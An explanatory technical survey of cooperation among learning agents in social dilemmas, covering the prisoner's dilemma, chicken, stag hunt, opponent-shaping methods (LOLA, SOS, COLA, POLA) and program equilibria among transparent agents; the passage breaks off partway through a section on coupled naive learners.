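# Robustness of learned cooperation in social dilemmas beyond the prisoner's dilemma

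## What is a social dilemma, and what can learning agents see of each other?

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person has a reason not to, whether temptation or fear. For example, residents around a lake all want clean water, but each saves some trouble by dumping rubbish in it. Economists, biologists and philosophers have studied such situations since the 1950s using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Computer scientists now study them too, by building software agents that learn by trial and error. When two such agents learn side by side, they often settle on an outcome that is bad for both. Agents with some insight into each other can do better, at least in the prisoner's dilemma, the most famous social dilemma.

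### Games, equilibria and efficiency

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. With two players and two actions each there are four combinations, and a payoff matrix lists them. By convention the actions go by the names "cooperate" and "defect", and four letters stand for what a player can receive:

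| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Player defects** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The game is symmetric, so the opponent faces the same table. Research in this area usually calls the other agent the "opponent", even when the two agents' interests partly agree. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, prefer "co-player" for such cases. They sort games by how the payoffs relate. Agents may share a single reward, like a team, or their rewards may sum to zero, so that one agent's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes. "General-sum game" is a broader term for any game whose payoffs need not add up to a constant.

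A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A player using a mixed strategy picks each action with some probability. If players can use mixed strategies, every game of this kind has at least one equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. An equilibrium need not be Pareto efficient, because two players may both prefer an outcome that neither can bring about alone.

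*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) lists the conditions that make a two-player matrix game a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection (R > P) and more than cooperating with a defector (R > S). It must also pay more than an even chance of being the only defector or the only cooperator (2R > T + S). Players must also have at least one motive to defect. The motive can be greed, where defecting against a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one (T > R), or fear, where defecting against a defector pays more than cooperating with one (P > S).

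### Three games from four letters

The order of the four payoffs distinguishes the three standard dilemmas. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) uses the payoffs below for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. The stag hunt payoffs are from Leibo and colleagues.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Order | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 30 | 0 | 40 | 10 | T > R > P > S | greed and fear |
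| Chicken | 30 | 0 | 40 | −30 | T > R > S > P | greed |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | R > T > P > S | fear |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two accomplices in separate cells, each of whom goes free by confessing while the other stays silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in 1950, without the prison story, which the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied. In Hutter's version, defecting earns 40 rather than 30 if the opponent cooperates, and 10 rather than 0 if the opponent defects. Defecting is therefore dominant, meaning that it is the better reply to whatever the opponent does. Two players who follow their own interest both defect, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is also the only one of the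 four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient, since both players would get 30 instead of 10 if they both cooperated.

In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and swerving counts as cooperating. Hutter's matrix for it differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in P, which falls from 10 to −30. Going straight is still the better reply to a driver who swerves (40 against 30), but swerving is now the better reply to a driver who goes straight (0 against −30), so neither action dominates. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. The driver who goes straight gets 40 and the one who swerves gets 0, so each prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each driver swerves three times in four and averages 22.5, and they crash in one encounter out of sixteen. Mutual swerving would give both of them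 30, but it is not an equilibrium, because either driver could then gain by going straight. The game is also called "snowdrift", as in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can go after a hare alone. Each does best by matching the other's choice, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Both players prefer the stag equilibrium, which gives each of them 4 rather than 1. But doubt about the partner can keep them from it, because a lone stag hunter gets nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does. A hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to do either then averages 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. Hare has the higher average whenever T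 + P > R + S, and game theorists then call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant.

All of this concerns a one-shot game, which the players play only once. In an iterated game, the same two players play repeatedly and can base each action on what has happened so far, so they can reward and punish each other. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. If both players know how many rounds there will be, they both defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then can't bring a later reward either, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Without a known last round, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even in the prisoner's dilemma.

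Repetition alone does not make a game iterated in this sense. Hutter's agents play a one-shot game a thousand times and adjust themselves after each play, but they never condition their decisions on earlier rounds.

### How naive learners drift to defection

A learning agent of the kind discussed here has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A one-shot game with two actions needs only one parameter, θ, which a standard S-shaped function converts into a probability of cooperating, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The agent learns by making small changes to θ. The gradient is the slope of the agent's expected payoff as θ changes, and a gradient step adds that slope times a step size δ to θ. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call an agent a naive learner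 if it takes such steps on its own payoff while treating the opponent's parameters as fixed.

Let q be the probability that the opponent cooperates. With Hutter's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's expected payoff simplifies to

V = 10 − 10p + 30q.

The agent loses 10 by cooperating and gains 30 when its opponent cooperates, but it controls only p. The slope of its payoff with respect to p is −10 for any q, so every gradient step lowers p.

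Suppose that both agents start at one half, where each can expect 20, and that δ is 1. The slope in θ is −10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −2.5, and after one step p drops to about 0.08. If the opponent had not changed, the agent would now earn about 24. But the opponent has taken the same step, so both earn about 11.5. A second step lowers their cooperation probability to about 0.04 and their payoff to about 10.8, and the payoff then approaches 10. Each step would raise an agent's payoff if its opponent didn't change, but because both agents take these steps, each ends up with about half of its starting payoff.

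The result does not hang on these particular numbers. For any of the three games the slope in p is

−[q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)],

which is greed weighted by the chance that the opponent cooperates plus fear weighted by the chance that it defects, with a minus sign in front. In the prisoner's dilemma both terms in the bracket are positive, so cooperation always falls. In chicken the slope is 30 − 40q, which changes sign at q = 3/4, and the direction of learning depends on what the opponent is doing at the time. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, proved something more general about two-player, two-action games in which both sides climb their own payoff in very small steps. The players' average payoffs always approach those of some Nash equilibrium, and if their strategies settle at all, they settle on an equilibrium. The prisoner's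 dilemma has only one to settle on.

Memory can let players sustain cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but naive learners tend to defect anyway. A policy with one probability of cooperating on the opening move and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round can express tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues started pairs of naive learners from random policies of this kind, and the pairs learned to defect with high probability. The gradients were computed exactly, so noise does not explain the result. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes mutual defection as a common outcome for such learners. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) also uses naive learners as the baseline, with language models as both players.

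The obvious flaw is the assumption that the opponent's policy stays fixed. Each agent is part of the other's environment, and as Du and colleagues point out, that environment shifts whenever the other agent improves its policy. But dropping the assumption would not be enough in the one-shot game above. The opponent's slope is also −10 whatever the first agent does, so even an agent that perfectly predicted the opponent's next step could not change it. An agent can influence that step only if the opponent's gain from cooperating depends on the agent's own policy. Memory of earlier rounds can create this dependence, and so can the ability to predict decisions.

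### Seeing decisions and seeing learning

Decision transparency is an agent's ability to predict or inspect how its opponent will act against it. For example, when a shop promises to match any competitor's price, its rivals know how it will respond to a price cut before they make one, and they can work out that the cut will win them few customers. The philosopher David Gauthier used the word "transparent" for players whose intentions are fully visible to others. Nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but they predict one another well enough to be at least "translucent", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public before they act. Open-source game theory studies the extreme case, in which the players are programs that read each other's source code before acting. *Formalization,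 Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) includes a weaker form, in which a program receives only a belief about its opponent's program.

An agent has learning transparency when it has access to, or a model of, the way an opponent updates its policy. For example, one of two flatmates might notice that the other does a little less washing-up each time the dirty plates get cleaned without his help. She can't tell whether he will wash up tonight, but she knows how his habits are changing. If she leaves the plates in the sink for a week to reverse that change, she is using opponent shaping, which means choosing her own behaviour to steer how he learns.

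Having one kind of knowledge doesn't give an agent the other. The shop's rivals may not know how the owner will rewrite the sign after a bad quarter, and the flatmate can't see tonight's decision.

Most published methods assume only one of the two kinds of transparency. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) write in *Parametric Open Source Games* that research on agents that inspect each other has mostly used symbolic programs and logical proofs, while research on gradient learners usually lets each policy depend only on its own parameters. Methods for shaping an opponent's learning mostly belong to the second group, but they differ in the information they need. According to Lee and colleagues, the hand-derived ones need the opponent's parameters, payoffs or learning rule, whereas some later ones use only their own history of play. Hutter is unusual in giving agents both kinds of transparency.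 Each agent can predict how the other will act against it and can also anticipate the other's next gradient step. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, such pairs almost always learn to cooperate when the settings are well chosen.

The prisoner's dilemma is an easy test in one respect, though, because it has a single cooperative outcome that both players would like to reach, and the only difficulty is getting there without being exploited. Many real conflicts have no such point of agreement. A buyer and a seller may both want a sale but prefer different prices. Two drivers who meet on a narrow bridge both want to avoid a collision, but each wants the other to reverse. In games like the drivers', known as chicken, insight into the other side can make cooperation harder, since an agent that foresees its opponent giving way has a reason to press on. Hutter found cooperation much harder to reach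 in chicken. The question is whether agents with insight into each other still cooperate when they prefer different cooperative outcomes.

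## How does anticipating an opponent's learning produce cooperation?

Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) in 2017 to replace the naive learner's assumption that the opponent's policy is fixed. A LOLA agent follows the gradient of the payoff it would get after the opponent's next learning step. In many games that step depends partly on the agent's own policy, so the agent can gain by choosing a policy that makes the opponent learn to cooperate.

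### Differentiating through the opponent's next step

Take two agents, A and B, with one parameter each, x for A and y for B. Their expected payoffs, V_A and V_B, depend on both parameters. If A were naive, it would follow the slope ∂V_A/∂x. Under LOLA, A assumes that B is a naive learner about to take a gradient step of size η, the opponent learning rate. That step would move B's parameter to

y′ = y + η ∂V_B/∂y.

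A then climbs V_A(x, y′) instead of V_A(x, y). A change in x now affects A's payoff in two ways. It changes the payoff directly, and it also changes the step that B is about to take, because the slope of V_B depends on x as well as on y. The chain rule adds the two effects:

∂V_A/∂x + η (∂V_A/∂y)(∂²V_B/∂x∂y), with the slopes of V_A taken at y′.

When η is small, this splits into three terms that use only the current parameters:

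| Term | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | ∂V_A/∂x | gives the slope A would follow if B stood still |
| Anticipating | η (∂V_B/∂y)(∂²V_A/∂x∂y) | corrects that slope for where B is about to be |
| Shaping | η (∂V_A/∂y)(∂²V_B/∂x∂y) | moves x to where B's next step helps A more |

Through the anticipating term, A adapts to B's step as given, whereas the shaping term reflects A's power to change that step. When each agent has many parameters, the products become matrix products, but the same two terms remain. Foerster and colleagues left out the anticipating term to concentrate on shaping. Hutter keeps it and uses the exact slope instead of the small-η approximation.

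In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma without transparency, neither agent's policy affects the other's slope. The anticipating and shaping terms are therefore both zero, and LOLA agents defect, as naive learners do.

### Why shaping favours tit-for-tat

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma A can respond to what B did in the previous round. A stripped-down version with Hutter's payoffs shows why this matters. Let B cooperate with the same probability q in every round. A looks at B's last move and cooperates with probability a if B cooperated and b if B defected. Cooperating costs B 10 in the current round, but it raises the chance that A cooperates in the next round from b to a, and A's cooperation is worth 30 to B. The slope of B's average payoff in q is therefore

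−10 + 30(a − b).

B learns to cooperate when a − b is greater than 1/3. Tit-for-tat has a = 1 and b = 0, which makes the slope +20. Unconditional cooperation has a = b = 1, which makes the slope −10, so B would learn to defect.

Suppose that a, b and q all start at one half, that A assumes η = 0.01, and that both agents adjust their probabilities directly. A then follows these slopes:

| | Naive | Anticipating | Shaping | Total |
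|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (cooperate after cooperation) | −5 | +1 | +9 | +5 |
| b (cooperate after defection) | −5 | −1 | −9 | −15 |

The naive term lowers both a and b, because cooperating reduces A's payoff by 10 and each case comes up half the time. The anticipating term is small. It reflects B's coming drop in cooperation from 0.5 to 0.4, which means that raising a reduces A's payoff by less and raising b reduces it by more. The shaping term is the largest, because a higher a or a lower b makes cooperating more profitable for B, and A gains a lot when B cooperates more.

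After A takes two steps of size 0.01 against a naive B with the same step size, a is about 0.60 and b is about 0.20. B's slope has risen from −10 to about +2, so B's cooperation, which fell at first, begins to rise. If A had also been naive, a and b would both have fallen to about 0.4, and B's slope would still be about −9.4.

The size of η matters. Below 0.005 in this example, the naive term outweighs the other two for a, and A stops rewarding cooperation. Hutter found a similar dependence in a full iterated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation was the most likely outcome for η between roughly 1 and 10. (There η acts on the parameters behind the probabilities, so its values are not comparable with the 0.01 above.)

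In Foerster and colleagues' original experiment, each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 0 and a lone cooperator −3. The discount factor was 0.96 per round. In 50 training runs with exact gradients, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, while naive learners averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled play, LOLA agents' probability of playing tit-for-tat fell to 66.4% and their average payoff fell to −1.17.

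Foerster and colleagues also paired different learners. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned more (−1.28 versus −1.54), but both did better than two naive learners playing each other. A second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, earned −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that LOLA agents earned against each other. Within this small set of methods, agents did not gain by looking further ahead.

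The Coin Game was a harder test. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. An agent gains one point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners took every coin they could reach. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

### The tandem game: when both agents expect the other to give way

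LOLA's prediction is wrong whenever the opponent is not a naive learner, and the most obvious such opponent is another LOLA agent. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, designed the tandem game to show the damage this can do. Two cyclists share a tandem but face opposite directions. Their parameters x and y measure how hard each pedals forwards, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. The payoffs are

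V_A = −(x + y)² + 2x and V_B = −(x + y)² + 2y.

The squared part penalises both cyclists when their efforts don't cancel out. The other part rewards each for pedalling forwards, which is easier. Let s stand for the sum x + y. The total payoff is then

V_A + V_B = 2s − 2s² = 1/2 − 2(s − 1/2)².

(Hutter prints the constant as 1/8, but expanding the payoffs gives 1/2.) The highest total payoff is 1/2, at s = 1/2. Two naive learners each follow the slope 2 − 2s and settle at s = 1, where the total is 0. They go past s = 1/2 because each ignores the harm to the other.

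Now let both use LOLA. A predicts that B will take the step η(2 − 2s), which would bring the sum to s′ = s + 2η(1 − s). In this prediction B makes up for part of whatever A does: if A raises x by 1, B lowers y by 2η, and the sum rises by only 1 − 2η. Pushing forwards therefore looks cheaper to A than it is. A's slope becomes 2 − 2(1 − 2η)s′, and B's is the same. Setting it to zero gives the resting point

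s = (1 − 2η + 4η²) / (1 − 2η)².

With η = 0.1, the sum is 0.84/0.64 = 1.3125 and the total payoff is about −0.82, so two agents that both try to shape each other earn less in total than two naive learners. With η = 0.2, the sum is 2.11 and the total payoff is −4.69. The losses grow without limit as η approaches one half.

The trouble starts with the shaping term. At s = 1, both agents' naive slopes are zero, so neither predicts any movement and the anticipating term is also zero. But the shaping term is 0.1 × (−2) × (−2) = 0.4, which pushes both agents forwards from a point where naive learners would stay. They stop at s = 1.3125, where each predicts that the other is about to move back by 0.0625. Neither does, and both make the same wrong prediction at every step.

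Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". If only A used LOLA and B were a naive learner, A would be right to predict that B would keep giving way. With equal step sizes and η = 0.1, x would rise and y would fall indefinitely while their sum stayed near 1.12, and A's payoff would keep growing. The collision occurs when both agents use LOLA and each expects the other to give way.

### SOS: fading the shaping term out

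Letcher and colleagues wanted an algorithm that keeps LOLA's cooperation without disturbing stable fixed points. A fixed point is a setting of the parameters where every agent's naive slope is zero. It is stable if the second derivatives there meet a condition that extends the one for a local maximum to several agents with different payoffs. In the tandem game, every pair with x + y = 1 is a stable fixed point.

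Dropping the shaping term preserves these points. The remaining naive and anticipating terms make up LookAhead, which Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser proposed in 2010. But LookAhead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, because they adapt to the opponent's learning without trying to influence it. Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, multiplies the shaping term by a factor p between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. The agent uses LookAhead when p = 0 and LOLA when p = 1.

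SOS sets p to the smaller of two values. The first keeps the combined update from pointing against the LookAhead update. In the tandem game with η = 0.1, LOLA in its small-η form stops at s = 4/3, because LookAhead's slope of −0.53 there cancels a shaping term of +0.53. SOS with the usual setting halves the shaping term at that point, which leaves a slope of −0.27, so both cyclists ease off. The second value shrinks with the square of the naive gradient once that gradient is small, so shaping fades near a fixed point.

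Letcher and colleagues proved that, with these rules, SOS converges to stable fixed points when it starts near them and its step size is small enough. Over 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS agents averaged a payoff of 0 each, while LOLA agents averaged −4/9. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS agents learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA agents.

But a stable fixed point can still be a poor outcome. In the tandem game, SOS only restores the naive result, which falls short of the best total. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Letcher and colleagues had to begin the fading late so that agents would not settle at a poor fixed point. Their version computes one p for all agents together, which assumes some coordination that independent designers may not have, so Hutter lets each agent compute its own. A LOLA agent can exploit an SOS agent in the tandem game, so designers face a dilemma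 in choosing between them.

### COLA: making the predictions agree

SOS limits the effect of LOLA's wrong prediction but does not correct it. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tried to correct it in *COLA*. A could model B as a LOLA agent, then as an agent that models A as a LOLA agent, and so on. If this sequence converges, each agent's predictions match what the other does. It does not always converge; in the tandem game with η = 1, the predicted steps roughly double with each further level of reasoning.

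Consistent LOLA (COLA) finds updates for both agents without computing the sequence. It trains two neural networks, one for each agent, that take both agents' parameters as input and output an update for their own agent. Training penalises any difference between the update A's network outputs and the update A would choose if B applied the output of B's network, and likewise for B. When both differences are zero, neither update relies on the false assumption that the other agent is a naive learner. COLA needs no derivatives beyond the second order, while each further level of reasoning in the sequence requires derivatives one order higher.

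Correcting the wrong prediction, which researchers had suspected of causing the arrogance, is not enough to prevent it. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent agents can still leave stable fixed points in the tandem game. In the limit of the sequence at η = 0.1, the agents settle at a sum of about 1.17 with a total payoff of −0.40, roughly half LOLA's loss but still worse than the naive learners' 0. Each correctly predicts that the other will stay put, and that if it eased off, the other would push a little harder to compensate. This second prediction is enough to keep both pushing too hard. The arrogance therefore comes from both agents shaping each other, and the false model of the opponent only makes it worse.

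Consistency improves stability at high learning rates. In the tandem game, COLA agents converged at η = 0.8, where LOLA and SOS agents did not. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, COLA agents defected at a low η of 0.03, but at η = 1 they learned a noisy strategy similar to tit-for-tat that earned close to the best total. Even then, the remaining gap between the networks' updates was large compared with other games, so the agents were only approximately consistent.

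### POLA: same behaviour, same update

Another weakness of LOLA, unrelated to the opponent's learning, is that what an agent learns depends on how its policy is parameterized. Suppose one agent computes its cooperation probability from θ and another computes it from 2φ, using the same S-shaped function. If they start at the same probability and use the same learning rate, the second agent's probability initially moves four times as far. With several parameters, the parameterization can change the direction of learning as well as its speed.

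Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed that the way a policy is parameterized can determine whether agents cooperate. They gave the agents one round of memory and used a separate parameter for each of the five situations an agent could face. With suitable settings, LOLA found tit-for-tat in all 20 runs whenever the game was a social dilemma. When they mixed the parameters with an invertible linear transformation, which still allows every policy, LOLA never found tit-for-tat. With neural networks as policies, LOLA failed when the gains from cooperating were small.

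Their remedy, proximal LOLA (POLA), measures the size of an update by how far the action probabilities move. The agent looks for the policy that maximises its payoff after the opponent's anticipated response, minus a penalty for departing from its current behaviour. It assumes the opponent updates in the same way. Both the payoff and the penalty depend only on what the agents do, so two agents that behave alike still behave alike after the update, provided there is a single best solution.

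Finding that solution exactly is usually too hard, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with repeated gradient steps. With this approximation, agents using neural networks also learned tit-for-tat, and the method kept most of its success with the mixed parameters. When agents could remember the whole history of play, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against an opponent that always defects, while LOLA agents often learned to defect all the time. POLA agents also collected a larger share of their own coins in the Coin Game. But POLA has more settings to tune and needs many more simulated games for each update.

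POLA does not make the two agents' predictions agree, and SOS and COLA both depend on how the policy is parameterized. Zhao and colleagues left combining these methods to future work.

### What an agent has to know

LOLA, SOS, COLA and POLA all need B's current parameters, payoffs and learning rule, including a guess at its step size. According to Lee and colleagues, they need this information again for every policy update. This requirement is hard to meet when the opponent belongs to someone else.

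Instead of using B's actual parameters, A can fit a model of B's policy to B's observed actions. When Foerster and colleagues tried this in the Coin Game, the share of own-colour coins fell from about 80% to about 60%. One reason is that many different parameter settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour, so A cannot tell which one B has from its actions. LOLA's update depends on which setting A assumes, while POLA's ideal update depends only on behaviour. Zhao and colleagues' POLA agents did only slightly worse in the Coin Game when they had to rely on a fitted model. However, the fitted model only describes how B acts, so A must still know or assume B's objective and how B learns.

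The calculation is also demanding. The shaping term contains a second derivative for every pair of one of A's parameters and one of B's, which means 25 entries for two agents with five parameters each and a trillion for two networks with a million each. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) says this quadratic growth makes LOLA impractical for language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* notes that estimates of these derivatives from sampled play are noisy. It also criticises LOLA, SOS and COLA for considering only the immediate effect on the opponent's updates. Later methods avoid this limit by learning to shape over many episodes.

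## What changes when agents can predict each other's decisions?

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents can make cooperation worthwhile for each other because they remember the last round. Agents that can predict each other's decisions can do the same within a single round. An agent that cooperates only when it expects its opponent to cooperate gives that opponent a reason to do so, even if the two never meet again.

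### Programs that read each other

Game theorists first studied this idea without learning. In a program game, each player submits a computer program, which reads the other player's source code and then picks an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the concept to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard; Moshe Tennenholtz formalised it further in 2004.

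Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With Hutter's payoffs, two players who both submit it earn 30 each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 10, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. But the code must match exactly, so renaming one variable would make two programs that work the same way defect against each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls this equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice.

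One alternative is a program that looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* explains, two such programs cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, and no opponent can exploit them. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains how they can cooperate when each must first prove that the other will. Suppose we can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof. The theorem says that the statement then does have a proof. "Both programs cooperate" is such a statement, because each program would find the proof and cooperate. In practice, however, it may be impossible to prove anything about the opponent's output if the opponent is a large neural network (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program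 Equilibria*).

Running the opponent's program is simpler than reasoning about it. A could run B's program to see how B acts against A, then copy that action. But if B's program does the same, the two programs keep running each other and neither reaches a decision. Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot solves this problem. With a small probability ε it cooperates without running anything, and otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result.

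Each call in the chain now has probability ε of being the last, so the probability that the chain continues past n calls is (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With ε = 0.001, a chain lasts 1,000 calls on average, and fewer than one in a hundred gets past 5,000. The program that ends the chain cooperates, the program that called it does the same, and so on back to the first program. Two copies therefore always cooperate, and each earns 30.

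A program that always defects does much worse. It gets cooperation only in the one game in a thousand where εGroundedFairBot doesn't look, so it earns

0.001 × 40 + 0.999 × 10 = 10.03.

An opponent also does worse by cooperating only some of the time than by always cooperating. If it cooperates with probability q, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability 0.001 + 0.999q, so the opponent's expected payoff is 10.03 + 19.97q, which reaches its maximum of 30 at q = 1. Two copies of εGroundedFairBot are therefore in equilibrium, as Oesterheld also notes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

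Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, except that it responds to the next simulation in the chain instead of the previous round. Because it responds to what the opponent does and not to how the code is written, two differently written versions can cooperate. The drawback is running time, a problem that the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also raises. With a smaller ε, the program loses less to defectors, but the chains are longer.

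Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when these programs are available. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than defect too. Transparent players can sustain cooperation in a program equilibrium, but they won't necessarily reach it.

### Hutter's model: a policy made of four probabilities

Hutter asked whether learning agents would arrive at something like εGroundedFairBot by themselves. Each of his agents has a policy made of four probabilities, rather than code, and can calculate exactly how the other agent's policy will act against its own.

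| Symbol | Probability that the agent… | Value for εGroundedFairBot |
|---|---|---|
| w | acts on a prediction of its opponent | 0.999 |
| u | cooperates when it acts without a prediction | 1 |
| a | cooperates after predicting cooperation | 1 |
| b | cooperates after predicting defection | 0 |

Hutter caps w at 0.999, so on average every agent acts without a prediction at least once in a thousand games. This cap serves the same purpose as ε.

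A's final action depends on where the chain of predictions stops. With probability 1 − w_A, A makes no prediction. With probability w_A(1 − w_B), A predicts a B that makes no prediction. With probability w_A w_B(1 − w_A), A predicts a B that predicts an A that makes none, and so on. Each additional pair of predictions multiplies the probability by w_A w_B, which is at most 0.998. The terms form a geometric series, so Hutter can sum them with a formula instead of running thousands of simulations.

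For two actions the formula is short. Let g_A = w_A(a_A − b_A). This is A's responsiveness, or how much A's chance of cooperating rises when B goes from certain defection to certain cooperation. Let f_A = (1 − w_A)u_A + w_A b_A, the chance that A cooperates with a certain defector. The two cooperation probabilities then satisfy

p_A = f_A + g_A p_B and p_B = f_B + g_B p_A.

Substituting each into the other again and again gives

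p_A = f_A + g_A f_B + g_A g_B f_A + … = (f_A + g_A f_B) / (1 − g_A g_B).

For two copies of εGroundedFairBot, f is 0.001 and g is 0.999, and the formula gives exactly 1.

B's incentive can be read off in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma with Hutter's payoffs, B earns 10 − 10p_B + 30p_A, which equals

10 + 30f_A + (30g_A − 10)p_B.

B does best by cooperating as much as possible if A's responsiveness is above 1/3, and as little as possible if it is below. The simplified iterated game had the same threshold for a − b, for the same reason.

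The formula also shows why prediction does not help naive learners. Hutter's agents start with all four probabilities near one half. Since a and b are then almost equal, responsiveness is close to zero and agents do better by defecting. A could become more responsive by raising a and lowering b, but with B's policy held fixed, A's payoff depends only on how often A cooperates, not on whether its cooperation is conditional. The naive gradient therefore lacks the incentive to become responsive that LOLA's shaping term provides, and both agents learn to cooperate less.

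### What the agents learned

In the prisoner's dilemma, Hutter tried seven values of the opponent learning rate η between 0.1 and 100. For each value, he ran 1,000 learning steps from each of 100 random starts and kept the agents' actual step size at 1.

The parameter η sets how far ahead each LOLA agent extends its opponent's current direction of learning. When η was far below 1, two LOLA agents always ended up defecting. Around η = 3, mutual cooperation was almost certain, and the average payoff was 29.79 out of a possible 30 for a cooperating pair. At η = 30, the average fell to 23.89, although mutual cooperation was still the most common outcome. The forecast becomes unreliable when η is large. Pairs of SOS agents, and mixed pairs of LOLA and SOS agents, behaved much like LOLA pairs.

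Agents cooperated even with different values of η (1 and 3), and the agent with the higher value did not earn more on average. But the best value of η is specific to this set of payoffs. If every payoff were ten times as large, the same η would make the anticipated step ten times as long.

The agents learned policies similar to εGroundedFairBot, but not identical to it. At η = 1, both cooperated almost always after predicting cooperation, but they differed from each other in the other three probabilities. The agent with the higher final payoff often defected when it acted without a prediction. Its partner often acted without a prediction, and often cooperated even after predicting defection. Their average payoffs differed only slightly, at 29.19 and 28.74.

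Hutter attributes these roles to a weakness in εGroundedFairBot. Against an opponent that nearly follows that policy, unconditional cooperation earns slightly more than conditional cooperation because it never triggers retaliation. One agent therefore drifts toward unconditional cooperation, and the other exploits this by defecting in the few games where it acts without looking at the first agent's decision. The shaping term keeps the first agent from drifting so far that its opponent would have no reason to cooperate at all. Small differences in the starting parameters decide which agent takes which role. Payoffs were still fluctuating after 200 steps, which Hutter interprets as a sign that the agents kept trying to exploit each other.

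Without shaping, nothing prevents the drift. Hutter tested this by starting both agents close to εGroundedFairBot, with w, u and a at about 95% and b at about 5%. By the formula above, two such agents cooperate only about two-thirds of the time at first, because each prediction in the chain adds another small chance of a lapse. But their responsiveness is about 0.86, so each agent gains by cooperating more, and both naive learners and LOLA agents reached high levels of cooperation early on.

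Cooperation between the naive learners began to decline after a few hundred steps. The easiest way for them to cooperate more was to make fewer predictions and forgive more defections, and both changes made them less responsive. Below a responsiveness of 1/3, the opponent gains by defecting. LOLA agents also became more forgiving, which keeps a single lapse from causing further defections, but they continued to act on predictions nearly all the time. Their cooperation lasted for the full 1,000 steps. Naive learners therefore fail to find the cooperative policy on their own, and they also lose it when they start with it.

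This is strong evidence for a narrow case. The agents know each other's parameters exactly, each policy has only four numbers, and the designer built in the option of acting on a prediction. The 100 runs at each setting have different random starts but all use the same payoffs.

### How much coupling do naive learners need?

Todorov and colleagues took a different approach. They left the learners naive and built the dependence into the policies. Agent A has a parameter x and agent B has a parameter y, and they cooperate with probabilities

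p_A = σ(x + γy) and p_B = σ(y + γx),

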